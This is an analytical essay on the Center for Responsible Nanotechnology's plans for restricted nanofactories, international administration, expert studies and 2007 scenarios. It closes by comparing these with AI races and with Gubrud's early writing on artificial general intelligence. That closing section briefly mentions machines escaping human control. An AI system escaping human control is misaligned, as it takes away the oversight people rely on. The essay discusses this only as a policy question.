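Cascio thought that openness might be a better protection than control. He said most experts considered open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, more secure than software whose code is secret. He also credited open access to the genome of the SARS virus with producing a treatment for the disease. In both cases, he argued, outsiders had so far done more good than harm with the information.

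Others had already applied this argument to nanotechnology. The blog post *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology* (2006) quotes a paper from 2000 that called open source safer than closed source, citing the reliability of complex systems and their security against computer viruses. The paper, available from the Foresight Institute, suggests a licence for nanotechnology software that requires anyone who changes a program to share the changes.

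CRN agreed with much of this. Open designs could lead to new weapons, it told Cascio, but also to new defences. Banning them might do little to reduce the weapons and would probably reduce the defences. CRN considered three possibilities:

- **Completely closed:** this would probably prevent hobbyists from building grey goo, but only if nobody in power was "insanely stupid". CRN would not count on that, and thought that even a worldwide dictatorship with complete control of the technology would be unsafe.
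- **Partly closed:** open designs are illegal, but people can still get unrestricted factories. Criminals and rebellious hobbyists would be dangerous, and CRN wanted much more research on how dangerous.
- **Open:** this would probably not be much more dangerous than the partly closed system, and people would be better able to respond.

CRN supported the last comparison by claiming that there would be a substantial danger of disaster if even a thousand people or groups had the technology, and that it was "not certain that the danger would be very much worse" with a million or a billion. This is hard to believe. If one person in a million would use a nanofactory for mass murder, a random thousand people would probably include no such person, while a billion would include about a thousand. CRN's claim could be right only if the first thousand owners were much more dangerous than average. Governments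 and armies might be, but they would still have nanofactories after everyone else got them.

Defence is also harder with physical weapons than with software. A programmer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to millions of computers in a day. Nanofactories could make a physical defence quickly, but people would still have to put it wherever an attack might come. By 2014, Phoenix expected attack to be much easier than defence, which would make it riskier to rely on open designs to keep up with new weapons.

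Designs can still be open when factories are restricted. Phoenix and Treder's catalogue would be available to anyone, and people could contribute free designs for the controller to approve. The operators could also publish the lock's design so outsiders could look for flaws before a criminal found one. This would keep much of what Cascio valued in openness, though inventors would still need permission to build and test a defence that resembled a weapon.

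In the 2008 review, Treder wrote that people almost always responded well to the idea of wide distribution with built-in restrictions. Treder thought the basic concepts seemed sound, but that designing and introducing such a system would be "anything but easy". Treder also accepted that there were good arguments for solutions that come from networks of people rather than from a central authority.

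The open development that Phoenix favoured when he spoke to GiveWell in 2014 would make the restricted nanofactory harder to achieve. The lock has to be in place before unrestricted factories spread, which is easiest if one organisation builds the first factory. If hobbyists in many countries develop the technology in small steps, they will have the tools and knowledge to build a factory without a lock, and nobody will be able to make them add one.

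## International administration and a single development programme

To get the lock in place in time, somebody had to develop the first factory, fit the lock and keep others from building their own version. CRN wanted governments to do this together, through one international development programme and a worldwide administration to oversee what the programme produced.

### Too little restriction and too much

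The restrictions had to be strict enough to keep weapons from criminals and terrorists, but not so strict that people turned to illegal factories. In the 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that governments might well be too strict, noting that the United States had recently blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to get affordable medicines to poor countries. Independent development programmes would be more dangerous than a black market, because they could bypass everyone else's rules from the start.

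In February 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced that in many areas a middle course was "demonstrably safer than either extreme". *Administering Nanotechnology*, an older, undated Foresight Institute post signed "Chris" and evidently by Phoenix, describes the aim more exactly. It says regulators should do enough to make people reasonably safe, but not so much that they encourage a black market or an independent military or commercial project. Phoenix hoped for a policy that would slow regulated development less than unregulated development.

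A middle course might satisfy most ordinary buyers, but one is much harder to find for a government that wants weapons, because any restriction tight enough to stop that government from making them also gives it a reason to build its own factory.

CRN proposed a single development programme. Treder called for this in January 2003, and that summer Phoenix wrote that it should be international. The programme would share its nanofactories widely, under tight technical limits, so that people could use them for disaster relief and for profit. It might even help with arms control, if somebody could restrain countries from developing the technology on their own.

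The risk that an unrestricted factory will escape rises with the number of programmes. If each of five independent programmes has a 10 per cent chance of letting one escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 41 per cent. Phoenix also wanted the joint programme to start early, because a country with its own established programme would be less likely to join. He admitted that it would be hard to persuade generals, politicians and industrialists to give up some control to avoid losing all of it.

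### Why build it at all?

This plan meant building the technology CRN feared. Treder defended it using the active form of the Precautionary Principle, which calls for the least risky option, rather than the strict form, which forbids anything that might cause harm. His example of the strict form was Mae-Wan Ho's demand that the people behind genetically modified crops prove them safe beyond reasonable doubt. For the active form, he quoted the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

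Treder thought CRN had found the least risky plan that was feasible, and argued that "the only realistic alternative to responsible development is irresponsible development".

Another possibility was that hardly anybody would develop it for decades. That is roughly what happened, although CRN could not have counted on it in 2003. Treder also warned that inaction would leave the world too ignorant to deal with misuse, but people can study nanofactories without building one, as CRN did. The argument is much stronger once several governments are seriously trying to build a nanofactory, because a careful government that stays out then leaves the work to less careful ones.

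People often asked Treder whether there was such a thing as irresponsible nanotechnology. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, replied with five requirements for the responsible kind:

- Take effective precautions against a new arms race.
- Prevent any one country, bloc or multinational company from monopolising the technology.
- Share the benefits as widely as possible, to avoid a "nano-divide".
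- Adopt sensible global regulations, since the technology could help or harm the environment.
- Guard against severe economic disruption and the social chaos and suffering it could cause.

A single programme would itself be a monopoly, so it fits awkwardly with the rule against monopoly. Treder's wording leaves room for such a programme, since it would not belong to any one country, bloc or company. But that would be true in practice only if no member could take the programme over, so much depended on how the administration worked.

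### Guardians, traders and sharers

Phoenix had started on that problem the month before he and Treder founded CRN. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix, 2002) drew on *Systems of Survival*, a book by the urbanist Jane Jacobs that describes two codes of conduct that do not mix. Guardians, such as governments, armies and the police, protect what people already have, and may use force and deception to do it. Commercial organisations create wealth through voluntary trade, so they need to be honest and avoid force.

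Phoenix added an information system for people who give away things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as open-source software. According to a Foresight Institute post, Pat Gratton had already said that Jacobs missed a system. Gratton also thought the institute had so few guardians among its members that it tended to neglect their concerns.

| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
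| Way of acting | Taking | Trading | Sharing |
| Suited to | Preventing loss | Exchanges that benefit both sides | Things people can copy cheaply |
| Phoenix's example | Soldiers in a frontier fortress | A small neighbourhood shop | A programmer improving free software at 2 a.m. |
| Some of the rules | Be loyal; deceive for the sake of the task; shun trading | Be honest; compete; shun force | Publish all information; shun authority |
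| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |

The words "taking", "trading" and "sharing" come from the paper that Phoenix and Treder wrote for a conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in October 2003. The Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005) quotes the paper at length.

The systems suit different kinds of transaction. If a thief steals a car, the thief gains a car and the owner loses one. Phoenix called this a zero-sum situation and thought guardians should deal with it. If a farmer trades spare wheat for another farmer's spare eggs, both are better off, so the situation is positive-sum. A programmer who gives away a copy of a program still has the original, and a million people can have copies too. Phoenix called this unlimited-sum and expected nanofactories to extend it from software to physical objects.

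One organisation cannot follow all three codes, because they contradict one another. It cannot, for example, both publish everything and deceive its enemies. Jacobs called the results of mixing codes "monstrous moral hybrids". She described a police department that tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and the officers made many false arrests.

At first, Phoenix thought separate branches within a single organisation would be enough. *Administering Nanotechnology* proposes three branches, each of which would work out its own answer to a policy question before they negotiated a compromise. By December 2002, in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix thought that even separate branches would be difficult to run, and wanted several organisations with clear lines of responsibility and a shared infrastructure. He compared this infrastructure to the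 Internet, which a government agency started and which companies and hobbyists then built up. With nanofactories, guardians could regulate, companies could charge for products, and volunteers could improve both the factories and the designs.

A medical device shows how they might divide the work. In 2003 Phoenix imagined a surgical robot smaller than a hypodermic needle. Suppose that a group of volunteers designs one:

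- **Information:** The volunteers publish the design, and strangers find faults and improve it. They want credit for their work but do not ask for payment.
- **Guardian:** A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the robot is safe for patients and whether anyone could use it as a weapon. It might allow only hospitals to make the robot, and punish anyone who broke that rule.
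- **Commercial:** Companies sell a version that is easier to use, train surgeons and handle repairs. Phoenix expected free products to work well but to be less convenient, as Linux was compared with Microsoft Windows.

Phoenix thought the biggest problem might be getting the volunteers to accept regulation. Shunning authority is one of their rules, and frustrated designers might buy or build an illicit factory. He hoped their long training would also teach them responsibility. He also pointed out that researchers who experiment on people already have to submit their plans to a review board.

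Funding could be just as difficult. A company has little reason to pay for clinical trials if its competitors can then copy the robot for free, so either taxpayers would have to pay or the robot would remain untested. Keeping dangerous designs secret would also be hard, because a design might have been public for months before the regulator realised that the robot could easily be used to kill someone.

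Real institutions mix the systems more than Phoenix's theory allows. He himself cited Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation, as an example of a safety regulator, and the FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. Such mixtures need safeguards, but they can work. The theory is a better criticism of CRN's own lock, which Jacobs could reasonably have called a hybrid because it would both enforce safety and collect licence fees.

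### Twenty years to build

After Treder presented the Darmstadt paper, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) put out a press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). In it, Treder estimated that creating an international administration "might take as long as twenty years". Phoenix had written that summer that it might take more than a decade, and that a joint development programme would have to start even sooner.

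These estimates do not fit CRN's forecasts. In an interview with Nanotechnology Now, CRN expected molecular manufacturing in ten to fifteen years, and in January 2005 Treder forecast that it would almost certainly arrive by 2020. If the administration took the full twenty years to set up, governments that started in October 2003 would have finished in 2023, at least three years after the technology was forecast to arrive.

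Treder concluded that they should hurry. They might have finished in time if the work took only a little more than ten years, and an incomplete administration might have been better than none. But Treder (2006) also warned that policy made at the last minute was likely to be ineffective and could make the problems worse. By CRN's dates, the plan barely met the requirement to be realistically feasible.

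Twenty years was not a pessimistic estimate, given that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs, and a few countries with nuclear weapons still have not joined. But an administration that took the full twenty years would have opened in 2023, when there were still no nanofactories to administer. It is hard to imagine governments funding it for that long as CRN's forecast dates passed.

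### Would countries join?

The country most likely to build the first nanofactory would have the least reason to share it through an international programme. A lead of a few weeks might give it a decisive military advantage, which it would lose by joining. Countries with no hope of building one first would gladly accept a share. Agreement would be easiest before anyone knew who was ahead, but few governments would take the technology seriously at that stage. A government with a strong reason to negotiate would probably already have its own programme to protect.

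In *Administering Nanotechnology*, Phoenix wanted all the major industrial countries represented, and said that each group would have to see joining as in its own interest. He thought this would probably take "an unusual degree of humility and pragmatism".

Governments tried something similar with nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to take over all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, was already trying to build a bomb. The Soviet Union did not trust the United States enough to accept the offer and wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

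Countries that joined could also cheat. Scientists on a joint programme would learn how to build a nanofactory and could go home and build one without the lock. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs that belonged to Urenco, a uranium-enrichment venture set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Pakistan used them in its bomb programme.

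The best inducement to join would be the factories. If the joint programme was well ahead and shared its products generously, a country that stayed out would have to spend billions to get something its neighbours already had. This inducement weakens as development gets cheaper. At the $100 million that Phoenix expected within a decade, dozens of countries could afford to develop their own. The joint programme would then have to finish before all of them, and would face the same pressure to cut corners as any other competitor.

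### Who would restrain the administration?

By 2008, Treder and Phoenix listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. CRN's book chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008) also gives this risk its own heading, "Destructive global governance". An administration that could shut down every nanofactory on Earth could obviously become oppressive in this way.

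Phoenix relied on the three kinds of organisation to keep one another in check. In the December 2002 paper, he expected any organisation that overreached to make bad decisions, lose ground to the others and be attacked by those whose territory it had invaded. But he admitted that this could take a long time, as it had in the Soviet Union, and that nanotechnology would develop too quickly to allow for the delay. If an organisation held power where it did not belong for even a few years, others might be tempted into "a radical and destructive solution".

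The balance is also uneven, because commercial and information groups both shun force, so only guardians could physically stop other guardians. The other groups might still restrain them without force, as courts restrain governments in many countries. But those courts rely on officials' long habit of obeying them, which a new worldwide administration would lack. If the administration became a tyranny, there might be no country outside its reach to oppose it or take in refugees.

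### Gubrud's route

Gubrud had asked less of governments, at least to begin with. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he proposed that countries promise not to build enormous arsenals or the facilities for making them, and let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory, but he did not propose a joint development programme. He thought others could check this promise because he most feared the sheer mass of weapons, which is harder to hide than a new design.

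Monitoring would have to be continuous. If a country's hidden factories doubled in number every 12 hours, monthly inspections would leave time for 60 doublings between visits, though the country would run out of energy or materials long before the 60th. Even if each doubling took five days, the country could have 64 times as many factories by the next visit. Sensors that constantly measured heat and electricity use would be more helpful than visiting inspectors.

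Apart from nuclear disarmament, Gubrud thought the most important immediate step was a worldwide treaty against putting or testing weapons in orbit and against aiming at satellites from the ground. He was appalled that the United States had just tested a ground-based laser against a satellite. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but governments have still not agreed on a general ban. Gubrud also wanted governments to settle who owns the resources of the sea and outer space before nanofactories made those resources worth fighting over.

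Gubrud also considered complete nuclear disarmament urgent, though he had just argued that nuclear weapons might help to stabilise a confrontation between countries with nanofactories. If countries gave up their nuclear weapons before the monitoring worked, they would lose their strongest deterrent against a rival.

His final goal was nearly as ambitious as CRN's. Countries would have to develop an "integrated international security system", which he described as in effect a single global regime. He hoped to avoid a global tyranny by letting each country keep its local laws. Like CRN, he thought this would be politically difficult. The only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and they are fewest in peacetime, when governments could achieve the most. Once a serious crisis began, countries would probably pull out of a weak agreement.

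Gubrud's early steps have one clear advantage over CRN's programme, because a ban on weapons in space would be worth having even if nobody ever built a nanofactory. But they would do little about criminals and terrorists, who were a large part of the reason for CRN's lock.

### From one programme to many workshops

CRN became less attached to central control over time. In 2003 Phoenix thought an international administration would probably be necessary. By 2008 he and Treder said only that some form of international regulation might be required, and Treder was open to solutions from networks of people.

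One such solution appears in a scenario on the Foresight Institute website, in which knowledge of molecular manufacturing and access to it are widespread. Anyone tempted to misuse the technology, and any state that tries to take control away from its citizens, has to face "a knowledgeable and empowered populace". The scenario's author considered this the least likely of four possible worlds. An informed public might well expose a secret laboratory, but it could do much less about a surprise attack that was over in a few hours.

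By 2014 Phoenix preferred open development by hobbyists and academics to a secret government programme, partly because open development would have no military component. GiveWell's notes call this "a reversal from his previous position", but he had not recommended a secret national programme in 2003. He could have preferred open development to a secret programme and still thought an international programme better than either. The notes do not mention an international programme, so he had probably stopped expecting one.

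The new plan was far smaller. A donor could begin by paying a group of experts to assess whether a crash programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for hobbyists. If the experts favoured hobbyist development, the donor could hire a few scientists to design cheap tools and projects for hobbyists. Phoenix's model was RepRap, which Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to build a 3D printer that could make its own plastic parts. Phoenix thought that, with a good start, hobbyists had a reasonable chance of making objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. He did not expect them to build a nanofactory soon, because that would take too much money and coordination.

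In 2003 Phoenix had warned that every independent programme added to the danger, and a worldwide movement of hobbyists would create hundreds of them. He was now accepting a greater risk from individuals in return for a smaller risk of war. That trade is reasonable if war is the worst danger, as CRN had always said it was.

But armies can read what hobbyists publish, so a government could follow their progress, design its weapons in advance and then secretly fund the final stage itself. Phoenix thought hobbyists would struggle to reach that stage, which is also where a lead would matter most.

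## The research agenda, the expert Task Force and the eight scenarios

In 2014 Phoenix suggested that a donor pay experts to assess the dangers, which he had wanted for at least ten years. CRN had a list of "Thirty Essential Studies" by the end of May 2004, when Nanotechnology Now's *May 2004 Nanotechnology News* (2004) mentioned it by title. CRN then recruited a Task Force of outside experts, and in 2007 it organised the writing of eight scenarios about how nanofactories might arrive.

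### Thirty studies at once

The studies fell into five groups, according to the catalogue entry in MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, from an online library of teaching materials. The groups run in roughly the same order as CRN's argument, and most of the disputes about that argument fit into one of them. ("Bootstrapping" means using simple tools to build better ones until they can build a factory.)

| Group | A dispute that belongs there |
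|---|---|
| Fundamental theory | Whether a machine can build things by pressing molecules together, as Drexler thought and Smalley denied |
| Possible capabilities | How fast and how accurately such a machine could work |
| Bootstrapping | Whether a factory would follow the first assembler within months or only after decades |
| Products | Whether quick prototypes would make complicated products quick to design |
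| Policy | Whether anyone could stop an arms race, and who should oversee the factories |

CRN wanted all the studies to run in parallel because it thought a crisis was coming. It would be more natural to do them in order, since nobody can say how dangerous an arms race would be without knowing how fast the factories could copy themselves.

Treder (2005) explained in *Does 10% = Halfway?* why time was short. People would have to understand the risks, then make policy, then design and then create institutions, which "could easily take twenty years". He thought the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen years. If each of the thirty studies took six months and researchers did them one after another, understanding the risks would alone take 15 years. If they did the studies in parallel, it might take a year or two.

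The drawback is that the policy researchers would have to start without the technical answers. They could still work out the consequences of different assumptions, as Gubrud had done when he supposed that factories might double in 15 minutes. But if a race looked disastrous with a doubling time of 15 minutes and manageable with one of five days, a government would find it hard to act on the results without knowing which figure was closer to the truth.

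When Treder was writing, companies and environmental groups, including DuPont and Environmental Defense, wanted more research on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. He concluded that if governments spent 10 per cent of their nanotechnology budgets on those risks, it would not get the world even halfway to safety, because it would leave out molecular manufacturing. He thought the thirty studies might get it halfway, but people would still have to put the answers into practice, probably worldwide.

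CRN could not pay for thirty studies, so it also asked for volunteers. In October 2004 it opened Wise-Nano, a website that anyone could edit, built on the same software as Wikipedia. *CRN announces the Wise-Nano project* (2004) invited users to ask questions, answer them and find research partners. Phoenix, who ran the site, wanted chemists to work there with lawyers, economists, doctors and ecologists.

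The announcement also shows why CRN needed outsiders to check its figures. CRN claimed that a nanofactory could build networked computers for everyone in the world for less than $1 million. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, $1 million buys ten million kilowatt-hours. By Phoenix's own estimate of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that is enough to make 40 tonnes of product, or about six milligrams for each of the 6.4 billion people then alive. A computer that small might be possible, but its screen would be too small to read.

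CRN published its own long technical study, *Molecular Manufacturing: What, Why and How*, on Wise-Nano. In the press release that Bradbury reproduced, Phoenix said the study showed that developing the technology would be "relatively straightforward". The study did not directly address the military, economic or political consequences, which CRN covered in other papers.

### The Task Force and its essays

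CRN announced the Task Force in August 2005. Accounts of its size range from more than 50 members to more than 60. Its main product was 22 essays, which the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published in two batches of eleven in 2006.

The first batch came out in March. News coverage such as TechTaxi's *Weapons of mass destruction on an unprecendented scale* (2006) focused on the weapons and the opening of a "Pandora's box", but it also reported CRN's comparison of nanotechnology with electricity and computers, which had made almost every industry more productive.

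The second batch covered a wider range of subjects than those headlines suggest. The Foresight Institute's list, *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN*, includes essays by Steve Burgess on the economics of abundance and Don Maclurcan on developing countries, two by Freitas (one on the economic effects of a personal nanofactory), and a general piece on technological revolutions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

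Michael Vassar's contribution, *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), has the most direct bearing on who might join a race. Vassar called molecular manufacturing "the largest commercial opportunity of all time". He expected nanofactories to be fairly cheap to develop and to produce better, cheaper replacements for most durable goods, many other goods and all existing utilities. But the size of the opportunity worried him, given how suddenly it would come and its military importance.

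If Vassar was right, CRN's single international programme would have to compete with companies as well as governments. A government might stay out of a race if nobody threatened it, but a company could want to be first for the money. The government of the country where that company operated would be unlikely to leave such a powerful weapons factory in private hands, so a company's lead could quickly become a national one.

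Not all Task Force members shared the founders' views on control. Cascio, for example, objected to the restricted nanofactory. The essays were separate pieces by individual authors, so they are not a joint finding on whether an arms race was likely or a lock would work. Judging by the titles, many contributors also took the nanofactory for granted. Such essays could help with the last two groups of studies but could not settle the first.

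### Eight stories with one fixed date

The scenarios were a more organised attempt to bring different opinions together. According to *Nano Tomorrows*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's introduction to them, CRN brought in more than 50 people from six continents as potential collaborators. They worked for several months in "virtual workshops", using conference calls, internet chat and shared online documents. The published working group list has 30 names, including Phoenix, Treder, Cascio and Anissimov.

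The organisers' only rule was that participants should expect nanofactories by 2022. Scenario planners call something a "critical uncertainty" if it would matter a great deal and nobody knows how it will turn out. CRN thought molecular manufacturing was an almost perfect example, and wanted to explore the different ways it might emerge.

Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site, published all eight in December 2007. The numbers only show the order in which the group finished them:

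1. *Secret Military Development*: the United States and China each build nanofactories in secret.
2. *Positive Expectations*: cheap home manufacturing machines prepare the world for nanofactories.
3. *Negative Drivers*: a pandemic wrecks the American economy, and the government turns to nanofactories to rebuild it.
4. *Presidential Commission*: an official report of 2019 explains how the United States fell behind.
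5. *And Not a Drop to Drink*: Singapore, which buys half its water from Malaysia, cannot agree on a price for a new contract.
6. *A Goal Postponed*: the story opens with scientists slowly coming to accept that molecular manufacturing is worth pursuing.
7. *Newshound Notebook*: the story consists of notebook excerpts from 2013 to 2018.
8. *Breaking the Fever*: climate scientists discover that their models badly underestimated global warming.

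CRN stressed that the eight scenarios were neither predictions nor outcomes it wanted. Even so, the Foresight Institute's *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities* predicted that many readers would think the dates were too early.

### *Secret Military Development*

The first scenario, which appears in full in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), begins with 3D printers that fall far short of molecular manufacturing. In 2011, insurgents in Afghanistan print several hundred small drones from a modified toy design and send them against an American base. In 2014, terrorists use similar drones to spread a deadly flu in four American cities. Quarantines and a quick treatment limit the deaths to a few thousand.

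Congress responds with the Fabrication and Bioterror Act, which requires manufacturers to build government controls into 3D printers and puts biology laboratories under close supervision. The president also starts a secret programme to develop molecular manufacturing for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. China has had its own secret programme since 2012, but the CIA has found no sign of it.

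The American programme succeeds in February 2017, three years before the Chinese one. Cautious managers then spend more than a year on tests. Once production starts, a new military device goes from proposal to field in about six weeks, and the staff say they could do it in two. But the president thinks the public now associates the technology with terrorism and decides to keep it secret, even if that means hardly using it. The technology's largest known use is to spy on Americans, with millions of tiny listening devices disguised as the radio tags on shop goods.

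China breaks the secrecy in August 2020, when it invades North Korea and disarms it in the "Six-Minute War", using thousands of tiny drones to destroy its missiles before they leave the ground. Other countries are shocked but eventually applaud. China then starts using nanofactories throughout its economy. Five months later, hobbyists in Texas find the American listening devices inside the tags on cereal boxes. The US government tries to blame China, but investigators trace the devices to the National Security Agency, and the president has to admit that the programme exists. The story ends with the president facing threats of impeachment and the public asking why the government hid a technology that could have relieved the oil shortage and helped the country keep up with China.

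Three American policies fail in the story:

- The 2014 law comes too late to stop the attacks, holds up biological research for months and drives community workshops underground.
- Secrecy wastes a three-year lead.
- Spying on the public destroys trust in the government just when it needs public support.

The controls inside the printers work better. People keep some old machines without them, but those soon fall behind newer models. This is a point in favour of CRN's restricted nanofactory, although an old printer is much less dangerous than an unrestricted nanofactory, which could make its own improved replacement.

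The ending is milder than CRN's usual warnings. The American president chooses not to use the country's three-year lead against China, much as Gubrud had expected of democratic leaders. China attacks only a small country with few nuclear weapons, and never fights the United States.

### *Presidential Commission*

The fourth scenario, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing*, is written as an official report dated August 2019. Its fictional commissioners investigate how the United States got into a struggle over nanofactories, and blame private inventors, Russia and bad American policy.

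Russia announces early on that it wants nanotechnology mainly for its armed forces, and China secretly helps. In 2013 Russia deploys a swarm of tiny surveillance devices on the Chechen border, and the Pentagon credits them with a 500 per cent increase in captured guerrillas. The devices are not really nanotechnology, but they make Russia appear to be ahead. In 2015 the CIA reports that the Russian programme is mostly propaganda. The Pentagon and most other people disagree, but later events suggest that the CIA was right.

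Meanwhile, the United States has almost stopped its own research. A medical study in 2012 links nanoparticles in an antiviral treatment to 5,200 deaths, and regulators respond with strict rules that also cover nanofactories, a quite different technology. Government support nearly disappears for five years, which the commissioners consider the most damaging mistake.

The race restarts in 2017, when hackers with Russian funding leak Zyvex's plans, showing everyone how far private researchers have got. In 2018 the president announces a "NanoManhattan Project", but it may not be fully under way until 2020. At the end, the commissioners hear that the Nanofactory Collaboration, a privately funded group, will make a major announcement the following month. The word "nanofactory" is prominent in the messages, so neither government seems to have won.

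Many American politicians made this mistake in the late 1950s. They believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when the United States was in front, and their fear helped to justify building more. The scenario illustrates Gubrud's point that fear of a rival's lead is enough to keep a race going.

The commissioners' main criticism of politicians is that small organisations and futurists had described the likely effects of molecular manufacturing for years, and leaders "simply chose not to listen". This criticism is less independent than it looks, because CRN was itself one of those organisations.

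### Comparing policies across the stories

CRN wanted readers to compare the scenarios, because a policy that works in one might be dangerous in another. Two more of the stories are useful for this comparison.

In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenario *Positive Expectations*, hobbyists start developing cheap home manufacturing machines in 2008. By the time nanofactories appear, people already have shared technical standards and years of practice. The older machines also meet much of the demand, so nobody gains enough from rushing to justify the cost and risk, and there is no immediate arms race.

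The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Negative Drivers* is much grimmer at first. A new disease kills about a tenth of the population of China and the United States, and trade collapses. The Gates Foundation offers $25 billion for molecular research and Congress adds $50 billion. The programme produces vaccines, cheap solar power and, in 2016, a nanofactory the size of a shipping container.

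| | *Secret Military Development* | *Presidential Commission* | *Positive Expectations* | *Negative Drivers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on machines | Work on new printers, but come too late | Few of them work | Approved blocks satisfy most buyers | Hackers get round some early limits |
| Large government programme | Succeeds, but secrecy wastes it | Starts too late | Not needed | Succeeds in public |
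| Private or open development | The law drives much of it underground | Gets ahead of the government | Leads the way | Takes over after the government's success |

Restrictions work best when people can already make most of what they want, as CRN had argued, and large government programmes work best when they are public and serve civilian needs. Both conclusions are sensible, but they come from only four stories, and the authors decided how every policy turned out. In *Negative Drivers*, for example, hackers give older factories the ability to copy themselves, and nothing terrible follows. Under CRN's own plan, people who could alter a factory that thoroughly might also be able to make weapons with it, so a different author could have ended the story with a massacre.

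A scenario can expose a weakness that planners have missed, such as a secret programme that its own government is afraid to use, but it cannot show how often that would happen. Eight scenarios do not each have a one-in-eight chance of coming true, and adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a plot needs ten events in a row, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

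The participants had to assume that nanofactories would arrive by 2022, so the eight scenarios are not evidence for that date. The rule also kept them from considering a future in which 2022 passed without a nanofactory, which is what happened. That future would have been a useful test of CRN's plan for a worldwide administration.

The scenarios were more accurate about simpler technology. Even without molecular manufacturing, desktop 3D printers became cheap and popular in the 2010s, and insurgents in Iraq and Syria attacked soldiers with small drones.

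### What became of the thirty studies

Nobody seems to have carried out the series as CRN designed it, though others did parts of the work. The 2006 National Academies review came closest to a study of fundamental theory. The committee had divided its original task into two questions about self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a product: whether it could make materials, and whether it could make devices with working parts. The committee then chose to add the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build with molecular precision, but left it open, so even the first group of studies remained unfinished.

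CRN covered some of the next two groups itself, with Phoenix's nanofactory design and the papers on how to develop one. But researchers have still not agreed on what sort of machine to build. Participants at a Foresight Institute (2023) workshop co-chaired by Marblestone shortlisted several quite different designs, including a molecular 3D printer, molecular Lego, assembly with scanning probe microscopes, and a combination of self-assembly with mechanical placement. Estimating how long bootstrapping would take requires knowing which of these to start from.

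Umbrello and Baum's 2018 paper is probably the nearest thing to one of CRN's studies on products and policy. In it, they estimate the net effects of molecular manufacturing on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence and space travel. They expected it to be good for wealth, the environment and space travel, and were unsure about surveillance. They didn't assume that the technology was feasible, which shows that policy research can start before the technical questions are settled.

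In 2015, Open Philanthropy was less sure that such research was worth funding, because it was highly uncertain how effective policy research could be while experts still disagreed about feasibility. This is a serious objection to running all thirty studies at once, since much of the policy work would be wasted if the machines turned out to be impossible or very slow. CRN's answer depended on its forecast that nanofactories might arrive in ten years, which would make some wasted research acceptable for the sake of being ready. With no nanofactory expected soon, it makes more sense to start with the chemistry and postpone most of the policy studies.

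## How the argument compares with analyses of AI races

No country or company ever raced to build a nanofactory, but several companies are now racing to build more powerful AI. People who worry about that race often share CRN's fears that competitors will go too fast and that none can slow down alone without falling behind. A few people wrote about both subjects, which explains some of the resemblance. The rest seems to have arisen independently, but the two groups expect different things to go wrong.

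### Gubrud on artificial intelligence

In 1997, five years before CRN existed, Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that information technology alone "may lead to essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable or very hard to develop.

He had in mind what he called "artificial general intelligence", and his paper contains the earliest known use of the term. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They would need to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but would not have to be conscious.

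Gubrud thought that people, rather than materials or technology, limited the scale of war. During the Cold War, even highly motivated weapons designers got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, and people resisted futile arms races. Computers would have none of these limitations, and a government could copy them without spending 20 years educating each one. Once computers replaced human brains, a country could order its war machine into action "without delay or resistance".

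A fully automated industry could also copy itself by building more factories, though Gubrud expected this to be much slower than molecular manufacturing. If such an industry doubled every six months, a rival that started a month late would still have about 89 per cent as many factories. The leader would therefore lack the sudden numerical advantage that makes a nanofactory race so unstable, at least at first. A country with a lead in AI would probably gain more from better designs and faster decisions than from numbers.

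Gubrud thought the worst case might be for nanotechnology to arrive at the same time as advanced AI or after it. AI could help to design the first nanofactories, which could then make far more powerful computers. People would have time to get used to an industry that copies itself if assemblers came early, but the change would probably be too fast to control if they came late. AI has come first. By this reasoning, the long delay that proved CRN's forecast wrong could make nanofactories arrive more suddenly if anyone ever builds one.

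Gubrud knew of the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control. He found that prospect frightening, but thought it would be worse if such powerful technology were "committed to warfare and divided against itself". Many later writers on AI would consider loss of control the greater danger.

### People in common, but few citations

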